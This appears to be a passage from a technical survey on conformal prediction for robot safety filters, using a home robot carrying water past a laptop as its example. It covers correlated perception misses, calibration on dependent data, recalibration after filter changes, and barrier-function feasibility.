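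If a correct answer only stops the glass and doesn't move it back, any three misses in the minute cause a spill. Spills then occur in 2.2% of episodes when misses are independent and in 5.3% when $r$ is 90%, so clustering still hurts, but far less.

### Correlated errors in a two-stage pipeline

The closest direct study of how conformal errors combine is Li's, on the security pipeline that classifies network traffic and then names the attack. Li measured the correlation between missing the true label at the first stage and missing it at the second, where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.30 over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but it ranged from -0.04 to 0.05 on one dataset and from 0.15 to 0.78 on the other.

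To find the cause, Li paired the two stages in different ways. On the dataset with correlated errors, the correlation was 0.51 whether the two stages used the same model or different ones. It fell to 0.01 when Li shuffled the cases so that each first-stage result was paired with the second-stage result of a different case. The errors therefore occurred together because some cases were hard for every model, and sharing a model added no detectable correlation. If the same held in kitchens, a second vendor's model would tend to miss the laptop in the same kitchens as the first, but network traffic is very different from kitchen images.

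An earlier version of Li's experiment produced an average correlation of 0.78 because the second label was another name for the first in all 20,958 cases checked. An error in one was therefore automatically an error in the other. A designer could make the same mistake with a robot whose extractor names an object and then looks up the rule for it. If the extractor mistakes the laptop for a book, it will also get the rule wrong, and the resulting correlation is no evidence of how errors are related from one second to the next.

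Correlation of this kind makes the union bound too high, but proving a lower figure requires data. Li tested the deployed pipelines on labelled cases and calculated an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the probability that either stage missed. With 397 test cases for one dataset and 109 for the other, the limit averaged 12.4%, higher than the 10% that the union bound gives without testing. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the average fell to 8.6%, but only seven of the twelve pipelines had a limit below 10%. When Li instead combined separate limits on each stage's error rate and on the overlap between their errors, the result was 9.9%, barely below the union bound.

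### What pairs of queries can establish

Li shows that for more than two queries, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the union bound can give a value below the true probability of at least one miss. If three queries always miss together, each with probability $p$, the rates sum to $3p$, and so do the pairwise overlaps. The difference is zero, but the probability of at least one miss is $p$.

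A valid bound subtracts fewer pairs. Link the queries so that every query connects to every other along exactly one path, which mathematicians call a spanning tree, and subtract only the overlaps of linked pairs:

$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \;-\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}} P(\text{queries } i \text{ and } j \text{ both miss}).$$

For the home robot, the natural tree links each query to the next. A run of five misses, for example, adds five to the first sum and subtracts four for its linked pairs, so every run counts once and the bound is the average number of runs per episode. With $r$ at 90%, neighbouring queries both miss with probability 0.9%, and the bound is $0.6 - 59 \times 0.009$, or 6.9%, close to the exact 6.7%. With independent misses, the bound is 59%, because neighbouring queries rarely both miss, so almost nothing is subtracted.

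This bound doesn't require the Markov model, only reliable figures for neighbouring queries. A designer could get these by labelling pairs of images taken a second apart, without recording whole episodes. But the pairs have to include enough joint failures, where both queries miss, to estimate how often they happen. Li proves that observing even one joint failure with 95% probability takes about $3/q$ labelled cases, where $q$ is the probability of a joint failure. For $q = 0.9\%$ that is about 330 pairs, and estimating $q$ accurately takes many more.

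Pairs can't settle the risk completely, however precisely the designer measures them. Li's proof uses three stages that each fail half the time, with any two failing together 27% of the time. These figures are consistent with two different patterns:

| Number of stages that fail | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |

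The probability of at least one failure is 73% in pattern A and 96% in pattern B. The spanning-tree bound on this probability is also 96%, the highest value that the pairwise probabilities allow. For a robot three seconds from the laptop, the probability that matters is that all three fail, which is 4% in pattern A and 27% in pattern B. To learn how often a given number of misses occur in a row, a designer needs labels for at least that many consecutive images.

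### Missed detections in consecutive frames

Research on self-driving cars offers evidence of both long runs of misses and isolated ones. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detections at nearby time steps are "highly correlated" because distance, surface and surroundings change slowly. In one example from recorded driving data, a detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again, probably because the car was far away and its black parts absorbed the laser light. A tracker that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would have lowered its probability that the car still existed from 99.9% to 11%. A tracker that modeled persistent misses would have lowered it only to 87.5%. When Motro and Ghosh added this persistence to their tracker, tracking improved notably with all three detectors they tried. The improvement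 suggests that real misses persist, but it doesn't show how long they last.

*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies the opposite pattern, in which a detector finds an object, misses it for one frame, and finds it again. The study looked only at these one-frame misses, so it can't show how common they are compared with long gaps. *Failing to Learn* (2017) also reports that neural detectors often fail to find objects consistently from frame to frame, even with little motion. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) starts by assuming that a detector finds every object in every frame with the same probability, which corresponds to the top row of the first table.

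Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of runs of missed detections on a simulated car. The car followed another vehicle towards a red light, while a two-state Markov chain determined when it could detect that vehicle. Once the car detected the vehicle more than about 75% of the time, detecting it more often hardly changed the success rate. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Piazzoni and colleagues chose the gap lengths themselves, so the experiment shows the harm that long gaps can do, but not how long real gaps last.

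Safety engineers already define some hazards by runs of consecutive errors. In a use case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If a miss follows a miss with probability 90%, a quarter of all runs of misses reach fourteen frames, whereas practically none do if misses are independent with probability 1%. *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for such detectors, therefore uses a separate formula to relate errors in single frames to hazardous sequences, and the formula can change with conditions such as rain. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections as a Markov chain with known switching rates, but notes that real rates may vary with weather, traffic and light.

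Studies of vision-language models have measured agreement between related answers more often than repeated errors. *Seeking in Space* (2026) asked models pairs of questions about a scene. The second question swapped the viewer's position with the object being faced, so its correct answer was the mirror image of the first. Proprietary models contradicted themselves on 10% to 37% of these pairs when they explored the scene actively. They almost never contradicted themselves when they estimated two distances and then compared them. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but checks of this kind don't identify which one, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out. Two matching answers can also both be wrong, which is the dangerous case for the home robot.

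Changing the viewpoint seems to change the answers. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) describes how models give the same object different captions as the camera moves. In *Bring My Cup!* (2025), a robot that tracked objects separately in each camera's view sometimes locked onto different objects of the same kind when one view was partly blocked. A moving camera might therefore cut a run of misses short, though neither paper tested that.

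For constraint extraction itself, nobody seems to have published how often an extractor that has just missed a constraint misses it again a second later. That rate is the one number the Markov model needs. The recordings for whole-episode calibration could supply it, but slowly, because at a 1% miss rate and with $r$ at 90%, a hundred episodes would contain only about seven runs of misses. Until someone collects such data, any figure in the "three in a row" column of the first table is possible for a real robot.

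### Calibrating on one continuous log

Dependence between queries also affects calibration. A designer could calibrate on a log of consecutive queries from one robot in one home, which would be much cheaper than collecting single images from many homes. But neighbouring images in that log are nearly identical, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate scenes.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the true joint distribution of the past and the future, separated by a gap of $\tau$ steps, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If $\beta(\tau)$ falls to zero as the gap grows, the process is $\beta$-mixing. Many Markov chains are $\beta$-mixing, with coefficients that fall exponentially. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022)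 proved in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* that ordinary split conformal prediction still works for $\beta$-mixing processes, with a small loss of coverage, if the process is also stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time.

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found a sharper bound. For a stationary process and a score fixed in advance, the probability of a miss on the next query exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

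$$\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

A larger gap reduces the second term but raises the first, and the best gap balances the two. Suppose $\beta(\tau) = 0.9^\tau$. With 999 consecutive queries, the best gap is about 51 and the loss is at most 6.0 percentage points, so a nominal 1% miss rate is guaranteed only to be at most 7%. The loss is at most 0.8 points with 9,999 queries and 0.1 points with 99,999, which would take about 28 hours to record at one query per second. The earlier bound, as Barber and Pananjady summarise it, has $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ in place of $\tau/(n+1)$. For 999 queries, that would allow a loss of about 23 points, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

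These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But Barber and Pananjady construct processes whose loss is about a quarter of their bound, so no theorem that assumes only stationarity and mixing can improve on it by more than a constant factor. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for Markov chains, where the loss becomes negligible only when the calibration set is much larger than the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the chain's state to stop depending on its starting point.

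If the extractor also uses the previous ten images, Barber and Pananjady's bound for 999 queries rises from 6.0 to about 7.1 points.

Stationarity may be the harder condition for a robot to meet, because every episode begins with the glass at the counter and ends on the far side of the table, and the light changes through the day. Mixing can fail too, but that doesn't always matter. If a kitchen is permanently sunny, the past always carries information about the future, so $\beta(\tau)$ never reaches zero. But if the queries within that kitchen are exchangeable, the calibration log and the new query have the same lighting, and coverage doesn't drop. Barber and Pananjady's more general theorem covers this case because it compares the sequence of scores with a rearranged copy of itself instead of requiring distant scores to be independent. The resulting threshold is valid for that home but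 may be far too low for another.

All of these bounds apply to one query at a time. They can restore the 1% miss rate per query, but they don't limit how many episodes contain a miss or how many misses occur in a row. Oliveira and colleagues also bound the share of misses over a long stretch of queries, but like the running error rate of adaptive conformal inference, this doesn't show how the misses are grouped within episodes. The supermartingale argument requires a miss rate that holds given the past. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) comes closer to providing one, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of unlimited data.

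### Voting and remembering

If single answers are unreliable, the robot can ask several times and take the majority answer, as Brunke and colleagues' system does. If each of three answers independently omitted the laptop constraint 1% of the time, the majority would omit it only 0.03% of the time.

Shared difficulty removes much of this gain. In the earlier example, where most misses occur in the one kitchen in ten that is sunny, the majority is wrong 0.23% of the time even if the votes within each kitchen are independent, nearly eight times the rate for fully independent misses. Voting over the last three seconds helps even less when misses persist. With $r$ at 90%, at least two of three consecutive answers are misses 0.99% of the time, so voting barely reduces the error rate.

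Majority voting can weaken a conformal guarantee. If each of three answers misses with probability at most 1%, they average at most 0.03 misses per vote. A vote fails only when at least two answers miss, so up to 1.5% of votes can fail. The failure rate reaches 1.5% if each answer misses 1% of the time and misses always come in pairs. A designer who wants to use voting should therefore compute a single score from all three answers and calibrate that score.

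Enforcing every constraint that appears in any of the last three answers is safer. This can only lengthen the list, so it preserves the per-query guarantee. Once the robot has three answers, it loses the laptop constraint only after three misses in a row, which happens in 0.006% of episodes if misses are independent and in 5.3% if $r$ is 90%. More generally, Li proves that if errors are positively dependent in a strong sense, at least one of several answers is less likely to fail than under independence, but all of them are more likely to fail together. For two answers that each fail 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.30 lowers the chance that either fails from 9.8% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%. Li calculated these figures from the measured correlation and did not test a redundant system.

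The robot could also remember each constraint until the task ends, while its cameras keep track of the object. If the laptop is on the table throughout, the extractor then needs to identify its constraint only once. The robot lacks the constraint at some point in the episode only if the extractor misses it on the first query, which has probability 1% however the later misses cluster. If the glass takes twenty seconds to come near the laptop, the robot lacks the constraint at that point only if the extractor missed it on all of the first twenty queries, which has a probability of 0.14% with $r$ at 90%.

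Unnecessary constraints accumulate in the same memory. If each answer from the extractor independently has a 5% chance of wrongly forbidding the robot from carrying water over the table, that rule will be in force by the end of 95% of one-minute tasks, and the robot can't finish them. Forgetting constraints after ten seconds limits this buildup, but then ten misses in a row can again leave the laptop unprotected, as happens in 2.3% of episodes with $r$ at 90%. Memory also can't protect a phone that somebody puts down halfway through the task until the extractor has recognised it once.

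Neither repetition nor memory helps in a kitchen where the extractor never recognises the laptop. If the 1% consists entirely of such kitchens, sixty queries help no more than one. The robot would need different information, perhaps from a second camera angle before it leaves the counter. Li's results suggest that a second model looking at the same image may not provide that information.

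## Does the filter change the data on which its coverage was calibrated?

Calibration on recorded episodes assumes that new episodes resemble them, but switching on the filter can change the new episodes. Suppose the designer records the home robot carrying the glass straight across the table with the filter off, and calibrates a threshold on those images. With the filter on, the robot goes around the laptop. Its camera now photographs the screen from behind, and the extractor may mistake the laptop for a picture frame. If the designer records again with the filter on, the new images give a new threshold, which changes the list of constraints, the route, and therefore the images.

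*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this circular dependence for a related kind of filter, whose conformal margin allows for errors in the model of the robot's motion rather than for missing constraints. The paper gives a short example in which adding the margin makes a safe system unsafe.

### A margin that causes the failure

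The state is a single number $x$, which starts at random between 0 and 1 and is safe as long as $x \ge 0$. The filter's model assumes that a command $u$ moves the state at speed $\dot x = u$. The true motion is

$$\dot x = -(1+x)\,u,$$

so the model has the direction wrong. The model error, which is the difference between the true and the modelled speed, has size $(2+x)|u|$.

During calibration, a simple controller issues $u=-0.3$ for two seconds. The model predicts that $x$ will fall, but it rises, so every run is safe. The nonconformity score is the largest model error in a run. It occurs at the end, when $x$ is largest, and equals $0.3\,(1+(1+x(0))e^{0.6})$, which lies between 0.85 and 1.39. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 90% quantile of these scores:

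$$r = 0.3\,(1+1.9\,e^{0.6}) \approx 1.34.$$

The filter now requires the modelled speed to satisfy the barrier condition with a margin of $r$. With $h(x)=x$ and a slope of 0.5, this means $u \ge 1.34-0.5x$. The controller's command is still $-0.3$, so the filter replaces it with $1.34-0.5x$, which is between 0.84 and 1.34 in the starting range. The model predicts that this will move the state away from the boundary, but it actually moves the state across it. A run that starts at $x=1$ becomes unsafe after 0.63 seconds and all others sooner, so the probability of staying safe falls from 1 to 0.

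$x$ falls only because of the margin $r$. With $r=0$, the same filter would issue $-0.3$ or $-0.5x$, whichever is larger. Neither is positive in the safe set, so $x$ would never fall.

The safety argument combines two claims: that a new run's largest model error is at most $r$ with probability 90%, and that the barrier condition keeps any run within that bound safe. The second claim is correct, but the first requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which a different controller produced. The filter's larger commands cause an error of at least 2.5 at the start of every run, while no calibration score exceeded 1.39. Actual coverage is therefore 0%, and more recordings of the old controller would not reveal this failure.

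A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, and a conformal margin usually helps. In the cruise-control tests of *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, adding a margin to an otherwise identical filter raised the number of safe episodes from 249 to 277 out of 360. But the same gap in the argument appears outside this example. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) assumes exchangeability for a filter that switches between two controllers, but acknowledges that the filter may switch differently in deployment than it did while the calibration data were collected.

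### Recalibrating after each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the argument by working in rounds. In round $j$, the robot runs with margin $r_j$, and the designer computes a conformal threshold $q_j$ from $n$ recorded runs. This threshold is valid for the current filter. The next filter will behave differently, so they add a term $M_{j+1}$, an upper limit on how much the change of filter can raise the largest error of a run from the same starting state. Their theorem says that if $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + M_{j+1}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recordings,

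$$P(s_{j+1} \le r_{j+1}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

where $s_{j+1}$ is the largest error in a new run with the new filter. The proof compares the old and new filters from the same start. If the error stays below $q_j$ with the old one, it stays below $q_j+M_{j+1}$ with the new one. The barrier condition then keeps the whole run safe with the same probability. This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. Here the filter update takes the adversary's place.

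The added term depends on the new margin, which the designer hasn't chosen yet. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit changes the largest error by at most $\kappa$. The smallest margin that satisfies the theorem is then

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j < r_j,\\[2mm] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \ge r_j,\end{cases}$$

provided that $\kappa<1$. If the current margin is 1 and the recordings call for 1.2, the new margin has to be 1.4 with $\kappa=0.5$ and 3 with $\kappa=0.9$, because the increase may itself cause larger errors. With $\kappa \ge 1$, the errors may grow as fast as the margin. In the example with the wrong sign, $\kappa$ is at least 2, and no margin can work. Whatever $r$ the designer picks, more than 10% of runs with the resulting filter have an error above $r$.

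Each round is valid on its own, but the margins settle down only under a stricter condition. Let $e_j$ be the distance between $r_j$ and the ideal margin, the one that equals the 90% quantile of the errors that it produces. Then

$$e_{j+1} \;\le\; \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,e_j + \frac{|\eta_j|}{1-\kappa},$$

where $\eta_j$ is the error from estimating the quantile with finitely many runs. The first factor is below 1 only if $\kappa<1/3$. If the estimation errors never exceed $C$, the margin then ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of the ideal.

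The main test used a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, a coverage target of 90% and $\kappa=0.3$. Each of the 20 rounds used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for testing. The table gives the results of the last round.

| Method | Margin | Runs with errors within the margin | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
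| Recalibrate each round, nothing added | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate and add the term | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Both simpler methods missed the coverage target, but the robot did not enter an obstacle with either one. When an error exceeds the margin, the safety proof no longer applies to that run, but the run may still be safe, because the robot enters an obstacle only if the error pushes it the wrong way when it is close to one.

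In the other two tests, $\kappa$ was above 1/3, and the margins settled anyway. On an inverted pendulum, with $\kappa=0.8$, a single calibration already covered 98% of runs. On a simulated quadcopter, with $\kappa=0.6$, the circle was easy to see. A large margin made the quadcopter brake hard in front of obstacles, which made the motion model less accurate. The quadcopter got stuck on the way to its goal with the margin from a single calibration, but repeated calibration found a smaller margin that let it through.

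### Why the added term can explode

The designer has to know $\kappa$ before the theorem guarantees anything. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute it as $\kappa=\beta_T L_U$, where $L_U$ is the largest change in the command per unit of margin and $\beta_T$ is the largest change in the error per unit of command over a run of $T$ seconds. They show that

$$\beta_T = L_{\varepsilon,u} + (L_{\varepsilon,x}+L_{\varepsilon,u}L_\pi)\,L_u\,\frac{e^{\Lambda T}-1}{\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = L_x + L_uL_\pi.$$

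The bounds $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly the true motion responds to the state and the command. $L_{\varepsilon,x}$ and $L_{\varepsilon,u}$ do the same for the model error, and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the command responds to the state.

The exponential comes from feedback. A slightly different command takes the robot to a slightly different place. There it moves differently and receives a different command, and both take it further from the original path. In the worst case, the gap between the two paths grows at a rate proportional to its own size. With $\Lambda=0.1$ per second, the last fraction in the formula is 23 after 12 seconds and about 4,000 after the home robot's 60 seconds.

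This formula can't give the maze's $\kappa$ of 0.3. Away from obstacles, the robot's command changes by 0.6 for every metre it moves, so $\Lambda$ is at least 0.6. The exponential then exceeds 1,300 after 12 seconds, and $\kappa$ is far above 1. The formula overestimates $\kappa$ there because the controller steers all runs towards the same goal, which brings their paths together. The designer can instead estimate $\beta_T$ from recorded runs, with some loss of confidence, but the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

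### When one more constraint changes the route

For a constraint extractor, $\kappa$ may not exist, because a constraint is either on the list or not, whereas a motion margin can grow by a millimetre. Suppose the robot can pass the laptop on either side and prefers the left. In every episode, the laptop constraint's worst nonconformity score is 0.9 if the robot passes on the left and 0.7 if it passes on the right. The extractor also proposes an unnecessary constraint about a book, with a score of 0.8. When the filter enforces the book constraint, it blocks the left side.

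Recordings from the left give a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold the filter enforces the book constraint, so the robot passes on the right, where the scores reach only 0.7. Recalibrating on these new recordings lowers the threshold to 0.7. The filter then no longer enforces the book constraint, so the robot returns to the left and misses the laptop constraint in every episode. The next recalibration raises the threshold back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats.

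The added term could prevent this only if it were very large. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so changing the filter can raise them by at most 1, but adding 1 to the threshold makes the filter enforce every candidate.

The theorem also allows the designer to avoid estimating $\kappa$ by keeping the old threshold whenever the new recordings show that an equal or lower one would be enough. The filter then doesn't change, so $M_{j+1}$ is zero and the old threshold remains valid. For example, if the designer records with the filter running at 0.9 and finds that 0.7 would have been enough, the designer can keep 0.9, although the robot then takes an unnecessary detour.

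This check needs more recordings than the 19 episodes that suffice for an average guarantee of 5%. For a guarantee that applies to the particular recordings in hand, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace $\alpha$ with the stricter level $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this level is positive only with at least 600 episodes. If the episodes are independent, an exact calculation needs only 59, with the largest score as the threshold. Each further threshold the designer tries requires a new set of recordings and adds another 5% chance of wrongly accepting a threshold.

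### Why planners that ask for help are protected

In Ren and colleagues' work, the robot's actions also affect what it observes next, but the guarantee holds without an added term. The calibration sequences contain only correct actions. For a new task, the hypothetical sequence of situations that would arise if the robot always acted correctly is exchangeable with the calibration sequences, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all its scores are below the threshold.

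In that case the real task matches the imagined one at every step. The first situation is the same in both, so the robot's set of options contains the correct action. The robot takes that action, with a person's help if the set has several options, so the second situation is also the same, and so on to the end. The real task can differ from the imagined one only after a miss, and the miss probability already includes that task as a failure.

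This works because the threshold never affects which action the robot takes before a miss. A lower confidence requirement only makes the robot ask more questions. The argument holds only if the person answers correctly, the arm carries out each action as planned, and the scene doesn't change while the robot waits for a reply. There must also be a unique correct action, or a rule that selects the same one in calibration and deployment.

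A filter that enforces every candidate in the set has no such protection. If the set contains the false book constraint, the robot takes a detour it would not take under the true constraints alone. The images then differ from the calibration images, even if the set also contains the true laptop constraint on every query and so has missed nothing.

A designer can still use part of the argument. Record the calibration episodes with a filter that enforces exactly the true constraints, which a person supplies. In deployment, the robot follows the same path until either a miss occurs or an unnecessary constraint changes a command. Therefore

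$$P(\text{miss in the episode}) \;\le\; \delta + P(\text{an unnecessary constraint changes a command}).$$

The designer can estimate the second term on further recordings of the same kind by computing the calibrated list for each image and checking whether the extra constraints would have changed the command. If they would have in 10% of episodes, the bound rises from 5% to 15%. In a cluttered kitchen, an unnecessary constraint may change some command in nearly every episode, which would make the bound useless.

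### Hazards that ignore the robot, and a camera that moves with it

Many papers avoid this circularity by assuming that hazards move independently of the robot, as Lindemann and colleagues do for pedestrians and Kim and colleagues in *Predictive Semantic Safety*. Strawn and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that small shifts in the data reduce coverage only slightly, and checked in their experiments that the pedestrians' reactions caused no larger shift.

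The shift can be large when people react strongly. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that ignores this reaction. The car started with a very large safety radius around the predicted path. Recalibrating the radius after each round without an added term made coverage fall to nearly zero in the early rounds, against a target of 90%. This is probably because a distant car hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so recalibrating on those recordings gives a small radius, and the car then passes close enough to cause a much larger reaction. With the added term, the radius shrank gradually to about 0.78 and coverage stayed on target. In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others trained to avoid collisions, and the shift was so small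 that no method caused a collision.

The laptop doesn't react to the robot, so the assumption of independent motion holds for it. But the camera moves with the robot, and the extractor's errors depend on the viewpoint. Suppose that in every kitchen the extractor fails to recognise the laptop from one viewpoint in a hundred, so the miss rate averaged over viewpoints is 1%. If the filter's detour always passes through the bad viewpoint, every episode contains a miss.

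*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for a walking robot that has to avoid chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs, and a room's nonconformity score is how much the boxes must be enlarged to enclose every chair from every sampled robot position in that room. The score doesn't depend on the route, so the guarantee holds for any route through those positions, including one the robot takes because of the enlarged boxes. In 100 simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every level tested, but it exceeded the limit at every level in a version that calibrated on the average over positions.

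The boxes must be enlarged more, because the enlargement has to cover positions that the robot may never visit. Dixit and colleagues recover some of the space during the run. If all the enlarged boxes are correct, each chair lies inside every box drawn for it so far, so the robot needs to avoid only the region where all of that chair's boxes overlap.

A constraint extractor could use both ideas. The designer would photograph each calibration kitchen from all the camera positions the robot might reach, with the arm in its various poses, and take the worst score. One label per kitchen would cover all the images in which the true constraints are the same. During the task, the filter could drop any candidate that has failed the threshold even once, and the book constraint would soon disappear. This is the opposite of remembering every constraint until the task ends. Dropping candidates this way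 keeps the 5% bound on the episode miss probability, but after a single miss the laptop is unprotected for the rest of the task. It also works only in a scene that doesn't change, because earlier images could not have shown a phone that somebody puts down halfway through.

### Limiting the change, or correcting for it afterwards

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new one may depart from it. The limit applies to the density ratio, which is how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce a given behaviour. If no behaviour becomes more than twice as likely, a 2.5% failure rate can rise to 5% at most. In the example with the wrong sign, the old controller never issued the filter's commands, so the ratio is infinite and a limit on it would have ruled the filter out. It would also rule out many harmless filters, because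 a controller without randomness never takes the detour that a new constraint requires.

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require such a limit, because its bound holds even when the filter causes the shift. However, it bounds only the long-run share of misses. In the kitchen with two routes, each miss would lengthen the list and send the robot right. Correct answers would then shorten the list until the robot went left and missed again.

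*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) replaces conformal prediction with a running test on data collected while the filter operates. For each candidate margin, it tests the hypothesis that the risk of exceeding the margin is still too high. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against that hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true and the accumulated evidence forms a supermartingale, Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 5%, however often the designer checks it. The method needs no offline dataset, so the filter cannot make earlier calibration data invalid. For the home robot, somebody would still have to label the true constraints in each task before the task could count as evidence.

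## Does a covered constraint mean safe motion, and a missed one unsafe motion?

Neither is true in general. The arm can carry water over the laptop even when the filter has the right constraint, and a missed constraint does no harm while the glass is still at the counter. To compute the probability of unsafe motion from the episode miss probability, a designer also needs to know how often misses lead to unsafe motion and how often it happens without a miss.

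### Splitting the probability of a spill

Every episode in which water passes over the laptop either contains a miss or doesn't. Let $m$ be the episode miss probability, $\lambda$ the share of episodes with a miss in which the robot also moves unsafely, and $\varphi$ the probability that an episode has unsafe motion but no miss. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe motion}) \;=\; m\lambda + \varphi \;\le\; m + \varphi.$$

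The equality holds because the two kinds of episode don't overlap, and the inequality holds because $\lambda$ is at most 1. Several failures contribute to $\varphi$, which by the union bound is at most the sum of their probabilities. The table gives a value for each quantity for the home robot.

| Event | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The episode contains a miss ($m$) | 5% | Whole-episode calibration, if new episodes resemble the recorded ones |
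| An episode with a miss has unsafe motion ($\lambda$) | 20% | Assumed |
| Covered, but no command satisfies the filter | 0.2% | Assumed |
| Covered, but the constraint appears too late | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Covered, but the laptop moves between queries | 0.3% | Assumed |
| Covered, but the arm overshoots | 3% | Assumed |

The last four rows add up to 4%, so the probability of unsafe motion is at most 5%. A designer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can claim only that it is at most 9%. With these values, halving the episode miss probability would lower the 5% bound to 4.5%, while halving the overshoots would lower it to 3.5%.

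The rows also affect each other, because the longer lists that reduce misses are more likely to leave the robot without a permissible command.

### When no command is permissible

A barrier function keeps the robot safe only if every state in the safe set has a command that meets the barrier condition. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, criticises papers that assume this without checking it. Such papers in effect prove that a robot is safe if some controller keeps it safe. Kim calls a function taken from geometry, such as the distance to the forbidden column, a *candidate* barrier function until someone verifies it under the robot's real limits.

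Braking shows why the check matters. In the earlier example, the filter cut the speed of a glass 5 cm from the column from 40 cm/s to 10 cm/s, as if the arm could change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it can brake at no more than $a = 1$ m/s². To stop in time from speed $v$, it needs a distance of at least

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is 8 cm at 40 cm/s. From 5 cm away, the glass stops 3 cm inside the column, whatever the filter commands. At 3 cm/s the stopping distance is less than half a millimetre, so a slow arm hardly has this problem.

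A badly chosen slope can make the condition impossible to meet even where the robot could still stop in time. With $k=2$ per second, the filter allows 60 cm/s at a distance of 30 cm. To stay within the speed limit as it falls, the arm would have to brake at $k^2d$, or 1.2 m/s², which it can't do. Full braking would still stop the glass 12 cm short of the column. With $k=1$, the filter allows only 30 cm/s at that distance, and the required braking is 0.3 m/s².

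Kim tested these effects on simulated robots among ten round obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. A robot that could change its velocity instantly never collided, even with a crude constraint that checked only the next position. With a similar constraint, a robot with limited acceleration collided in 87% to 93% of trials. At every speed limit tested, a barrier condition designed for limited acceleration prevented all collisions when its two slope settings were 1 or 2. With both at 5, the robot collided in 50% to 82% of trials, depending on the speed limit, but the program ran out of permissible commands in at most 7% of trials. An alarm triggered only by a failed program would therefore have missed most of these collisions.

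Many robot arms have a low-level controller that follows commanded joint velocities, and their safety filters model the arm as able to stop instantly. Kim considers demonstrations on such models weak evidence about robots with inertia, because the modeled arm can avoid fixed obstacles just by stopping.

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the extractor wrongly forbids the space above a book while the glass is already 5 cm inside it. With $k=2$, the barrier condition requires the glass to leave at 10 cm/s or more. If the way out is straight toward the laptop's column, 2 cm away, the laptop constraint allows at most 4 cm/s in that direction, so no command satisfies both. A slow arm can stop and keep the laptop dry, but the designer has to program that response separately, because an optimization with no solution returns no command.

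In another of Kim's simulations, a robot moved among 20 moving obstacles for 500 episodes. Adding a barrier filter to its learned policy reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 19.4% to 10.8%. Kim suggests that the remaining collisions may be due to conflicts between simultaneous constraints and the gaps between control steps.

### Constraints that appear too late

A correct constraint may come too late for the robot to obey it. Kim, Park and colleagues (*OcclusionCBF*, 2026) studied robots that can't see vehicles or pedestrians behind other objects. They assume that a hidden obstacle could be anywhere out of sight and move in any direction, up to a known top speed. Their filter allows a command only if the robot could still carry out a prescribed backup manoeuvre that avoids every place such an obstacle could reach and ends in a state from which the robot can stay safe.

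They prove that the filter then always has a permissible command and that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle whose motion the prediction covers. But the robot receives new predictions as it moves, and the guarantee holds only as long as the robot's current state allows the backup manoeuvre under each new prediction.

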